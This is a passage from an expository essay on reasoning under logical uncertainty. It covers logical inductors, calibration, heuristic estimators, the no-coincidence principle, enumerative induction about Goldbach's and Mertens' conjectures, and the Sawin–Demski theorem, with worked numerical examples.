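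Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate how this affects opinions with groups of seven sentences. PA can prove that exactly three sentences in each group are true, but it is hard to work out which three. The prices in each group late in the sequence must then add up to about $3. Without other evidence, each sentence might cost about 43 cents. If someone refutes one, its price falls to 0, and the other six must rise to an average of 50 cents to keep the total at $3. If someone proves one, the other six must fall to an average of about 33 cents.

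The student with the eight-row table also changed her mind about some sentences when she learned about others. The market has to reach a similar result without storing a probability for every combination of seven truth values. Its constraint is much looser because it fixes only the sum of the prices. After a refutation, all six remaining prices might rise equally, or one might rise by 43 cents while the other five stay the same. The outcome depends on other patterns that traders have detected, and several may apply to each sentence. For example, a sentence's price might rise because a well-supported sentence probably implies it, or fall because it probably implies something doubtful.

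### Calibration and bias

The theorems so far start with a pattern in mathematics and conclude that prices reflect it. We can also start with the prices and ask whether they match what turns out to be true. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims she gives an 80% probability are true, and similarly for other probabilities.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for efficiently computable sequences of provable or refutable sentences. Suppose the price of φₙ on day n is between, say, 75 and 85 cents for infinitely many n. If the proportion of true sentences among these φₙ converges, it converges to a number between 75% and 85%. If it converged to 60%, a trader could sell shares in these sentences for at least 75 cents each. The shares would be worth 60 cents on average, so the trader would gain an average of at least 15 cents per share, as long as it limited its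 unsettled bets.

The theorem guarantees much less if the proportion never converges. The clusters example shows how the proportion can fail to converge even when every price is sensible. The first sentence states that a certain digit of π is even. The next 10 sentences all state that a second digit is even, the next 100 that a third is, and so on. The digits come from the same rapidly growing positions as before. The sentences in each cluster make the same claim, so they are all true or all false. A reasoner who can't calculate the later digits should give every sentence in the later clusters a probability of 50%.

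Suppose, for illustration, that the clusters alternate between true and false.

| Cluster | Sentences in cluster | Truth value | True sentences so far | Proportion true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | false | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| 3 | 100 | true | 101 of 111 | 91% |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 101 of 1,111 | 9% |
| 5 | 10,000 | true | 10,101 of 11,111 | 91% |

The newest cluster always makes up at least 90% of the sentences so far, so one digit determines almost the whole record. Of the sentences that the reasoner priced at 50 cents, at least 90% are true at the end of a true cluster and at most 10% at the end of a false one. Her record passes through 50% on the way from one extreme to the other and looks good only briefly. When the proportion of true sentences doesn't converge, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning arbitrarily close to the right range.

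Garrabrant and colleagues explain why it doesn't help much here to correct for the correlation as a statistician would, with conditional probabilities such as the probability of one sentence given the truth values of those before it. The first n − 1 sentences have 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of truth values, so small errors in the conditional probabilities could add up to a useless estimate of the nth sentence's probability, which is usually what we want to know.

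A reasoner can also easily appear well calibrated while ignoring some of what she knows. Suppose she is certain of half the sentences in a list and thinks each of the others is 60% likely. If she gives all of them 80%, about 80% will be true, and her record will look perfect. A better test is to look for bias in parts of the list. Her probabilities are 20 points too low for the sentences she was sure of, and anyone who can identify those sentences can profit by buying them.

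Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors pass this test for any part of a sequence that an efficient rule can select, including a rule that uses the prices. If the average difference between price and truth value converges on the selected sentences, it converges to 0. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps returning close to 0. In the clusters example, when the rule selects every sentence, the average error swings between about +40 and −40 cents forever.

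Prompt feedback removes this exception. Suppose the rule selects sentences so far apart that a program can work out whether each one is true before the next one comes up, with a running time polynomial in the number of the day when the next one comes up. Then the average error on the selected sentences must converge to 0. If their prices were persistently 5 cents too low, a trader could buy one, find out the result, and have its money available again before the next bet.

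We can apply this to the clusters by selecting at most one sentence from each and skipping enough clusters to leave time to calculate the digit. The theorem allows the enormous gaps this requires. Each selected digit then counts once, however many sentences its cluster contains, so no single digit can dominate the record. If the selected digits are even half the time, the prices of the selected sentences must average about 50 cents.

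The stronger theorem on frequencies uses the same idea to cover the sentences in between. It uses only patient rules, which put a limited amount of weight on the sentences that appear before an earlier one is settled. If no patient rule can pick out clusters that are true more or less than half the time, the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 50 cents. The market then prices each sentence in the clusters correctly, even though the overall share of true sentences keeps swinging between about 9% and 91% whenever the clusters alternate.

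## Heuristic arguments as evidence

A logical inductor comes to rely on a prediction method after seeing it succeed. Mathematicians often change their minds sooner. Someone who first reads an estimate that a million should be the sum of two primes in thousands of ways may immediately become more confident in Goldbach's conjecture, without asking how well such estimates have done in the past. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) want to know what makes such an argument persuasive. They hope for a program that takes the argument and outputs the estimate it supports, much as a proof checker takes a proof and accepts or rejects it. The evidence would then be the argument itself, which anyone can write down, inspect and criticize.

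### The presumption of independence

The central rule is to multiply the probabilities of two events when we know how likely each one is but nothing about how they are connected, and to revise the result if someone later points out a connection. For two quantities X and Y, we estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating almost the same rule in 2012.

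About one in ln N of the numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes up to N. That number grows without limit, so this assumption gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

The same calculation for x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, also with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two reasons to doubt such a prediction. The calculated probability allows for the possibility that there are unusually few twin primes by chance, but not for the possibility that someone will notice a connection that changes the whole estimate.

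### Goldbach's conjecture worked through

The rough estimate for a million used a 1 in 14 chance of being prime for each part of the 500,000 splits, which gave about 2,500 splits into two primes. Smaller numbers are prime more often, so using a chance of 1/ln x for each part x raises the estimate to about 3,080.

The next step is to look for connections between the two parts. They add up to an even number, so they are both even or both odd. Both are odd in half of the splits, instead of the quarter that independence predicts, so the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A million leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so if the first part leaves 0 or 1, one of the two parts is a multiple of 3. The first part must leave 2 for neither to be a multiple of 3, which happens in a third of the splits instead of the four-ninths that independence predicts. A million is a multiple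 of 5, so if one part is a multiple of 5, the other is too, and this raises the estimate again.

| Divisor considered | Share of splits with no multiple, if independent | Actual share | Estimate after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 3,080 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 6,150 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 4,620 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 4/5 | 5,770 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 5,610 |
| all larger primes | | | 5,420 |

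A direct count finds 5,402. The argument also predicts, without assuming it, that even numbers divisible by 3 have about twice as many splits as even numbers of similar size that aren't, because the correction for 3 raises their estimate by a half instead of cutting it by a quarter.

If the splits are independent apart from these corrections, the chance that a million has none is about e⁻⁵⁴²⁰. This chance shrinks fast enough for larger numbers that the combined chance of an exception above a million is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Computers have checked the smaller numbers.

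The probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ covers only chance, not an arithmetic reason why a number can't be split into two primes. The odd number 1,000,001 has no such split, although the estimate before any corrections is also about 3,080. One of the two primes would have to be even, and the only even prime is 2, which leaves 999,999, a multiple of 3. Nobody knows of a similar obstacle for large even numbers, but the probability doesn't measure how likely someone is to find one.

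### Small revisions and large ones

Christiano and colleagues revise an estimate for the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ in a longer series of steps. Fermat's last theorem, now proved, rules out any solution in positive whole numbers. Their first estimate, which treats fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers as independent, gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. Checking that there is no solution with a = 6 and b no larger than 6 lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution whose numbers share a factor comes from a smaller solution, so not counting it separately lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range where they could coincide, which raises the estimate to 1.7%. Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%.

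For the cubic equation a³ + b³ = c³, the simple estimate predicts infinitely many solutions, though only about three among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is that a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

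Christiano and colleagues regard this reversal as unusual. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either. The heuristic estimate instead predicted infinitely many, very sparse solutions. Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### What an argument offers that a record does not

Suppose a program outputs 1 on each of a thousand randomly chosen inputs. Christiano and colleagues concede that this is better evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than a heuristic argument would be, because no overlooked connection could undo it. But we would get the same results if someone had scrambled the code beyond recognition, so they don't show which feature of the program produces the 1s, or what we could change without losing them. An argument that works from the code has to identify that feature. A critic can then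 ask whether two particular steps are independent, whereas a market price gives her nothing specific to question.

Heuristic arguments can also estimate probabilities too small to measure. SHA-256 is a standard program that scrambles data into 256-bit strings. Does any 256-bit input produce all zeros? If the output bits behave independently, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of doing so. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. If the chance for each input were instead 2⁻⁵¹², the answer would almost certainly be no, but we couldn't distinguish between these two chances with any feasible number of trials.

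Some sentences may have good arguments for them but no proofs. For example, a complicated rule might assign 0 or 1 to every number, with no apparent pattern or bias. Only an extraordinary run of 0s would then falsify the claim that, for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s. But a proof would have to use some structure in the rule, and if there is none, the claim may well be both true and unprovable. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such sentences are common, and that mathematicians rarely meet them because they prefer subjects in which they can prove things.

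### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments, and outputs a best guess of the quantity based on those arguments. The quantity can be the truth value of a sentence, 1 for true and 0 for false, in which case the guess is a probability. Unlike a proof checker, which settles a sentence only when given a valid proof, an estimator always outputs a number. It doesn't search for arguments, so the quality of its guess is limited by the arguments people supply.

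Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Anyone who can prove that X is at least 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
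- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "connects" precisely. The list still rules out some simple estimators, such as one that takes the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and we can prove nothing else about them. Then either both are 1, only A is, only B is, or neither is. The midpoint rule gives each of these four combinations a probability of one half, so the probabilities add up to 2 instead of 1. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

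### Propagating means and covariances

Their most developed attempt estimates the average output of an arithmetic circuit, which is a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. The inputs are independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. The simplest method goes through the circuit step by step, adding averages at each addition and multiplying them at each multiplication.

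Suppose the inputs are z₁ and z₂, and the circuit multiplies z₁ + z₂ by 1 + z₂. The two factors have averages 0 and 1, so the method outputs 0. The right answer is 1, because both factors contain z₂ and their product therefore includes z₂², whose average is 1.

A better method also tracks covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is 0 if they are independent. Here the covariance of z₂ with itself is 1. The additions leave this unchanged, so the two factors also have a covariance of 1. To estimate the product, the method multiplies the factors' averages and adds their covariance, which gives 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

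A circuit with a million steps has about half a trillion pairs of values, so we may want to track covariances for only the important pairs. In this method, an argument is a list of pairs to track, and the program sets all other covariances to 0. Another argument adds pairs to the list.

This is also where the method fails. Let X, Y and Z have average 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, as is that of Y and Z. Nobody has listed the pair X and Z, so the program uses 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

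1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

A square is never negative, so its average can't be either. The method's negative estimate therefore violates the requirement about proofs, although Christiano and colleagues say the method has the other five properties. Here the natural repair is to guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance, which raises the estimate to 0.42. But the same problem arises with relations among larger groups of quantities, where Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids exponentially more work. They could replace every negative estimate with 0, but this would discard the information behind the estimate, and a simple version would break the rule for sums.

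### Errors that nobody could predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, the average for each is 4.5 and the estimate for the sum is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 returns it to 90. The true sum is 78. Before the estimator receives the first proof, its estimate of its next estimate should also be 90. If it could predict a rise, it should have raised its estimate already.

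Bayesian reasoners satisfy a similar law, but the requirement is a poor guide to designing an estimator, because a program could meet it by recognizing questions about its own future estimates and answering with its current one. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a test that doesn't involve self-reference. The estimator's errors over a specified collection of random problems should average 0 and be uncorrelated with certain simpler estimates.

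This raised two difficulties. First, in one family of problems, finding the right weights for combining just two estimates is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical puzzle, which computer scientists believe no fast program can do. Second, an estimate can pass the test without being sensible. They consider the permanent of a square table of numbers, which for a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. If the rows are (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), the permanent is 0.31. Estimates from the row totals and from the column totals both give 0.31, and one from the grand total gives 1.36. For tables of this size, their formula for combining the three is row estimate + column estimate − total estimate + 0.5. It passes the test for tables of random numbers from a bell curve, but here it gives −0.24, although every number in the table is positive. They concluded that this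 approach was unlikely to succeed.

### Outrageous coincidences

The hope for a general estimator depends on true mathematical patterns having reasons that someone could state. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* uses his example of the digits of π. Nobody sees any reason why one digit should be more common than the others, so most mathematicians believe, without a proof, that none is. The post also discusses primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, which are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. This looked like a coincidence, but mathematicians found a heuristic explanation. Their only proof assumes strong versions of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

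The research group's 2025 conjecture makes Gowers's principle precise for reversible circuits. Such a circuit maps each string of 3n bits to a string of the same length, and never maps two strings to the same one. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs look random, about one in a thousand of these inputs should have an output that also ends in ten zeros. We therefore expect about a thousand such cases, and a circuit with none would be an outrageous coincidence.

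The conjecture is that a fast program can check for these coincidences, given a circuit and a short string of advice. For every circuit with no such case, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits no advice does. The advice is a weaker kind of explanation than a proof, because the program may also accept a few circuits that do have such a case.

Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, explains in a comment why the principle covers only extreme coincidences. Ten bits can specify about a thousand claims. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no particular reason. The post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, with one further plausible assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions.

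*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that the Alignment Research Center's work now centres on another idea, the matching sampling principle. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* describes this as the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that works from the underlying structure can do at least as well. The group is studying the principle in simple neural networks with random settings. If the principle is true, reasoning from structure need not be less reliable than the thousand test runs that Christiano and colleagues found more convincing in 2022.

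### How different is this from logical induction?

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues wrote that a system such as a logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture on noticing the heuristic argument for it. The system would learn to trust such arguments only after seeing that their predictions were accurate. In 2024 they described their own aim as deductive and logical induction as inductive, because logical induction gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far.

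We can test this contrast on the estimate for Goldbach's conjecture, using a long list of even numbers and, for each, the sentence "the number of ways to write this number as a sum of two primes is within 5% of the estimate". Each sentence can be checked quickly, so if the estimate stays that accurate, a logical inductor's prices for these sentences must rise. The two approaches therefore reach the same conclusion about these sentences, but the logical inductor doesn't require anyone to define a good argument.

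Goldbach's conjecture is a single sentence, and the logical induction criterion doesn't specify how much a formula's success on particular numbers should change the conjecture's price today. But the heuristic argument applies to the conjecture directly, by adding up the chances of an exception.

But the argument also relies on a track record. Multiplying probabilities is not a law of logic, and it gave the wrong answer for consecutive primes and for cubes. People trust it partly because it has so often been right, as it was about the 5,402 splits of a million and about Euler's equation. Christiano and colleagues accept this, comparing themselves to a reasoner who has noticed that a method predicts well and wants to understand it. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more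 than 75% of the conjectures. They warn that, without formal rules, their judgment may have biased this figure.

The record therefore supports the general rule, and the heuristic argument applies that rule to a sentence that has no record of its own. Garrabrant and colleagues have proved that logical inductors exist, but people still have to judge which heuristic arguments to accept, because nobody has a program that does so reliably.

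### Arguments chosen to mislead

A valid heuristic argument can make an estimate worse, whereas a valid proof from true axioms can't lead to a false conclusion. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and we have no reason to favour either value, so we estimate their sum as 0. Someone then proves that A is +1, and the estimate rises to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the estimate has moved away from it.

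A dishonest adviser can do this on a large scale. Suppose a sum has 1,000 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, and she reveals only the positive ones. The estimate reaches 500 although every calculation is correct and the true sum is 0.

Christiano and colleagues show that letting an opponent choose arguments too can fail to solve the problem. Suppose a sum has 900 terms, of which 300 are +2 and 600 are −1, so the total is again 0. One side reveals a +2 each time and the other replies with a −1. After 300 rounds the estimate is +300, because each +2 moves it twice as far as each −1. The opponent can correct this only by revealing the remaining 300 terms. In some infinite sums, the misleading terms never run out, and the debate drives the estimate towards infinity although the true sum is finite. Proved upper and lower bounds don't guarantee that an estimate settles either. In another of their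 examples, a suitable choice of arguments can push it back and forth between nearly −1 and nearly +1 forever.

Their first reply is that the estimate is still a reasonable opinion if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. If someone may have, the listener should consider how the arguments were chosen. When an advocate looks for the strongest case and produces a weak one, that is a reason to think no stronger case exists. The estimator can't make this inference because it has no information about who chose the arguments.

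They also think the problem may be limited to badly behaved quantities, such as sums in which large positive and negative parts nearly cancel. An estimate of the number of ways to split a million into two primes is much harder to distort. An adviser who wanted to make the number look small could reveal 100,000 splits that don't consist of two primes, but if they were spread evenly over the range, the estimate would fall only from about 5,420 to about 4,330. To bring it close to 0, she would have to reveal nearly all such splits. Her opponent could refute the claim that no split into two primes exists by giving a single example, 17 + 999,983.

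## Whether checked cases support a universal claim

Euler checked Goldbach's conjecture in 1742 for even numbers up to about 1,000. Nils Pipping extended the check to 100,000 in 1938, and by 2014 Tomás Oliveira e Silva had reached 4 × 10¹⁸. Nobody has found an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* gives these figures in its discussion of enumerative induction, the inference from cases to a universal claim. (Proof by induction, despite its name, is deductive.) Philosophers disagree about whether enumerative induction gives any support to mathematical claims.

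The mathematician George Pólya wrote the classic defence of plausible reasoning. In his basic pattern, A implies B and B is true, so A becomes more credible. This would be a fallacy as a proof of A. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, applies the pattern to Goldbach's conjecture and says the support is stronger when the conjecture has many true consequences, when they are varied and independent, and when they come close to the conjecture itself. For example, the theorem that every even number is the sum of at most six primes is better evidence than the theorem that every even number is the sum of at most ten.

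For a reasoner who can still learn from theorems, Pólya's pattern follows from Bayes' rule. If A implies B, conditioning on B changes her probability for A from P(A) to P(A)/P(B), which is a larger increase the less she expected B. Each checked case is a consequence of the conjecture, so it supports the conjecture, but it adds almost nothing if she was already almost sure of that case.

### The trouble with small numbers

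Gottlob Frege doubted that this kind of evidence suits arithmetic. He thought induction about the physical world works because one place or moment is as good as another under the same conditions, but "position in the number series is not a matter of indifference". He quoted Leibniz's examples: 3 and 6 are triangular numbers, 4 and 9 are squares, and 8 is a cube. If numbers differ this much, the fact that a claim holds for one gives no obvious reason to expect it to hold for the next.

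Alan Baker developed the doubt in his 2007 paper "Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?". Any number we have checked is small compared with nearly all the others, so the sample is biased. He called a number "minute" if we can write it in ordinary decimal notation, allowing exponents but not exponents of exponents. Every number for which anyone has verified Goldbach's conjecture is minute. As Paseau reports, Baker concluded that mathematicians should not, and in general do not, give weight to enumerative induction on its own.

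The history of Goldbach's conjecture partly supports him. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood wrote in 1922 that there was no reasonable doubt about it, when the largest check on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list went only to 10,000. Confidence had risen sharply after Georg Cantor published a table in 1894 of the number of ways to write each even number up to 1,000 as a sum of two primes. That number tends to grow, which a list of successful checks alone would not have shown. Near 100,000, it is always at least 500.

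### Two inequalities that eventually fail

Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x. A standard estimate of π(x), written li(x), is the integral of 1/ln t up to x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. Up to ten billion, it is about 3,100 too high. Jan Büthe showed that li(x) stays above π(x) for every x from 2 to 10¹⁹. But Littlewood proved in 1914 that the inequality reverses infinitely often.

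His student Stanley Skewes found the first upper bounds for where this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a bound of 8 × 10³⁷⁰ if the Riemann hypothesis is true and a tower of exponents, 10^(10^(10^(10^3))), if it is false. The tower isn't minute, so the entry uses it to argue that a property might hold for every minute number and still fail later. That part of the argument is out of date, because Carter Bays and Richard Hudson lowered the bound to about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ in 2000 without assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which puts an exception among the minute numbers. That exception is still far beyond the reach of a case-by-case search.

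The Mertens conjecture concerns a running total over the whole numbers from 1 to n. Numbers divisible by the square of a prime leave the total unchanged. Every other number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. In 1897 Franz Mertens, who had a table up to 10,000, conjectured that the total lies strictly between −√n and √n for every n above 1. Computers have since confirmed this up to 10¹⁶, and beyond n = 200 the total in that range never reaches 0.6√n. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 by showing that the total sometimes exceeds 1.06√n. Nobody has found a specific exception, although later work shows that there is one below e^(1.59 × 10⁴⁰), a number with about 7 × 10³⁹ digits.

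A heuristic argument would have correctly suggested that the conjecture was false. If the +1s and −1s behaved like coin tosses, the total would pass √n again and again. But the coin-toss model overestimates the size of the swings, since it makes an exception very likely long before 10¹⁶.

### Replies to the sceptic

The bias towards small numbers can strengthen the evidence for a conjecture. The number of ways to split an even number into two primes tends to grow, so if Goldbach's conjecture has an exception, it is most likely small. Paseau gives a similar example, Legendre's conjecture that there is always a prime between one square and the next. The number of primes in these gaps also tends to grow, so the early cases are the most likely to fail. The opposite holds for the conjecture that no odd number is perfect, meaning equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. Pascal Ochem and Michaël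 Rao proved in 2012 that any odd perfect number is greater than 10¹⁵⁰⁰, so checking small numbers is a weak test of the conjecture.

A sceptic can object that the trend in Goldbach's conjecture is itself extrapolated from small cases. Paseau replies that this circularity is harmless unless one rejects enumerative induction altogether, and that the heuristic estimate also supports the trend.

In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), Baker calls his earlier argument flawed and holds that the bias toward small numbers strengthens the evidence. Significant properties and boundary cases are more common among them, so checking small numbers usually tests a general claim more severely. Two failed inequalities show that anyone relying on the bias has to examine the particular conjecture, though they don't refute a claim about what is usually true.

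The prime-counting inequality could be expected to hold in early cases because the estimate li(x) tends to be too high. It in effect counts the primes up to x plus half the number of squares of primes, along with some smaller terms. The inequality can fail only where irregularities in the primes cancel this excess. Littlewood's proof shows that they sometimes do, but it relies on the growth of ln ln ln x, which is about 1.0 at a million and only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. Because this function grows so slowly, 10¹⁹ successful checks are weak evidence that the inequality always holds.

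Paseau's frontloading argument is more general. Let v(n) be the strength of the evidence from the first n cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every new case adds something, v(n) keeps rising but never passes 1, so it approaches a limit. After some point, the remaining cases together add less than 0.001. Nearly all the evidence that instances could provide therefore comes from an initial stretch of numbers, and the sceptic can't dismiss that stretch for being small.

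This is valid, but the initial stretch may be far too long for anyone to check. Suppose v(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰⁰). Every case adds some strength, but the first 4 × 10¹⁸ cases give a total of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸². A sceptic who accepts that more cases are better can still say we have almost no evidence so far.

### When instances lead to certainty

Bayes' rule shows what it would take for checked cases to make a reasoner certain. Suppose she gives "every number has property F" a probability of 10% and also has opinions about how far the property will hold.

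| Cases checked | Probability she gave beforehand to success in all of them | Her probability for the universal claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 10% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 50% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 12.5% | 80% |

Each entry in the last column is 10% divided by the entry to its left. The last column approaches 100% if the middle column keeps falling towards 10%, but if the middle column stops falling at 12.5%, it stays at 80% however many more cases she checks.

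In both situations she becomes almost certain about the next case. Her probability for it is an entry in the middle column divided by the previous entry, which covers one fewer case. This ratio approaches 1 because the entries approach a limit above 0. So any reasoner who gives the universal claim a positive probability comes to expect each next case to succeed, but a positive probability isn't enough to make her become certain of the universal claim.

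In the second situation, 2.5% of her probability is on completions in which each particular number (0, 1, 2 and so on) has property F, but the sentence "every number has property F" is false. These completions are consistent, though they sound contradictory, because a proof can use only finitely many of the instances. For example, if PA is consistent, it has a completion of this kind in which "PA proves a contradiction" is true, although no particular proof we could write down is a proof of a contradiction.

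Hutter and colleagues' prior gives such completions probability zero, because it requires the probability of a universal claim to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n cases all hold. Gaifman proposed this condition in 1964. Garrabrant and colleagues use the term "Gaifman inductivity" for the resulting demand that a reasoner's belief in a true universal sentence should approach certainty as she sees more and more of its instances.

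### From universal sentences to every truth of arithmetic

For a reasoner who is coherent over PA, Gaifman's condition has an extreme consequence. Mercier and colleagues prove it by working up from simple sentences to complicated ones:

1. Take a sentence of the form "some number has property F", where a finite calculation can check F. If it is true, the calculation for one suitable number proves it, so it has probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes every instance. The probability that one of the first n numbers has the property is then 0 for every n, so by Gaifman's condition the whole sentence has probability 0.
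2. A universal sentence is the negation of a sentence of this form. It therefore has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
3. Now take "there is a number x such that every number y stands in relation R to x". Step 2 has fixed the probability for each particular x. If some x works, that instance has probability 1, and so does the whole sentence. If none works, every finite list of instances has probability 0, and so does the limit.
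4. The negation of such a sentence has the form "for every x there is a y", like the twin prime conjecture. Repeating steps 2 and 3 covers sentences with more and more alternations of "every" and "some". Any sentence has only finitely many, so the process reaches all of them.

The reasoner must therefore give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, including sentences that PA can't settle. There is only one such assignment, and conditioning can't change it.

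Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, Gödel's technique would give a sentence stating that the formula does not apply to that sentence, and the sentence would be true exactly when it was false.

It is also impossible for a program to produce daily prices that approach 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one. Because a program computes the prices, a formula of arithmetic could express "for every k, there is a day after which the price of this sentence is always above 1 − 1/k". That formula would pick out exactly the true sentences, which Tarski showed no formula of arithmetic can do.

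Mercier and colleagues started from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's two demands of any theory of inductive reasoning, that its language be rich enough for scientific hypotheses and that its probabilities be accessible to someone who reasons with them. In 1982 Gaifman and Marc Snir had proposed adding empirical terms, such as terms for swans or planets, to the language of arithmetic. They interpreted the arithmetical part in the usual way and gave every arithmetical truth probability 1. Mercier and colleagues show that no arithmetical formula can define such probabilities, so no program can calculate them.

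Gaifman and Snir knew about this difficulty. They proposed to call the probabilities definable if a formula defined them for simple empirical sentences, which contain no "every" or "some" and whose probabilities determine the rest. Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic. They also show that dropping Gaifman's condition from the axioms isn't enough, because the condition follows from the other axioms if every interpretation contains only the objects that the language names.

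Their own weaker framework requires certainty only about what PA proves. An arithmetical formula can then define suitable probabilities, and a program can approach them in the limit. But for the reasons given earlier, no program can calculate these, or any other coherent probabilities over PA, to a known accuracy.

### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

Gaifman's condition covers sentences of any complexity. A weaker condition could require a program's probabilities to approach 1 only for true universal sentences whose instances anyone can check. On its own, this condition is easy to meet. A program can assign each such sentence a probability of 1 − 1/n on day n until it finds a counterexample, and 0 from then on.

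Combining these prices with logic creates a difficulty. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that if computable probabilities converge to 1 for true universal sentences and meet some plausible coherence conditions, they must converge to arbitrarily low values for some short, true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y". This statement of the result comes from *New report* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the workshop where Sawin and Demski found it.

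A sentence about its own price shows how this can happen. Let ψ be the sentence "for every k, there is a day after day k on which the price of ψ is below 1/k". If ψ were false, then for some k the price of ψ would be at least 1/k on every day after day k. That claim would be a true universal sentence that can be checked day by day, so its price would approach 1. Because the claim contradicts ψ, coherence would push the price of ψ towards 0, and the price couldn't stay at or above 1/k. Therefore ψ is true. Its price falls below every positive number, so if the price converges, it converges to 0, and the reasoner completely rejects a true sentence because she has learned so well from instances.

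Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no computable process can satisfy Gaifman inductivity and have fully coherent limits. They also conclude that no computable process can combine Gaifman inductivity with even a very weak form of coherence if it must be non-dogmatic, meaning it must not end up with an extreme probability for a sentence that nobody can prove or refute.

### What a logical inductor learns from instances

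Logical inductors are computable and coherent in the limit, so they can't satisfy Gaifman inductivity. They do learn a great deal about instances. One example is the sequence of sentences "no proof in PA with at most f(n) characters ends in a contradiction", where f is any computable function, such as the Ackermann function. If PA is consistent, it can prove each of these sentences by checking every proof up to that length. The sentences are short even when f(n) is enormous. By provability induction, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1.

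The market therefore comes to assign a high price to PA's consistency, even for proofs far longer than anyone could write down. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one stronger than PA. The argument also works for Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the price on day n of "there is no exception up to f(n)" approaches 1. This kind of extrapolation works even though the checked numbers are all minute in Baker's sense.

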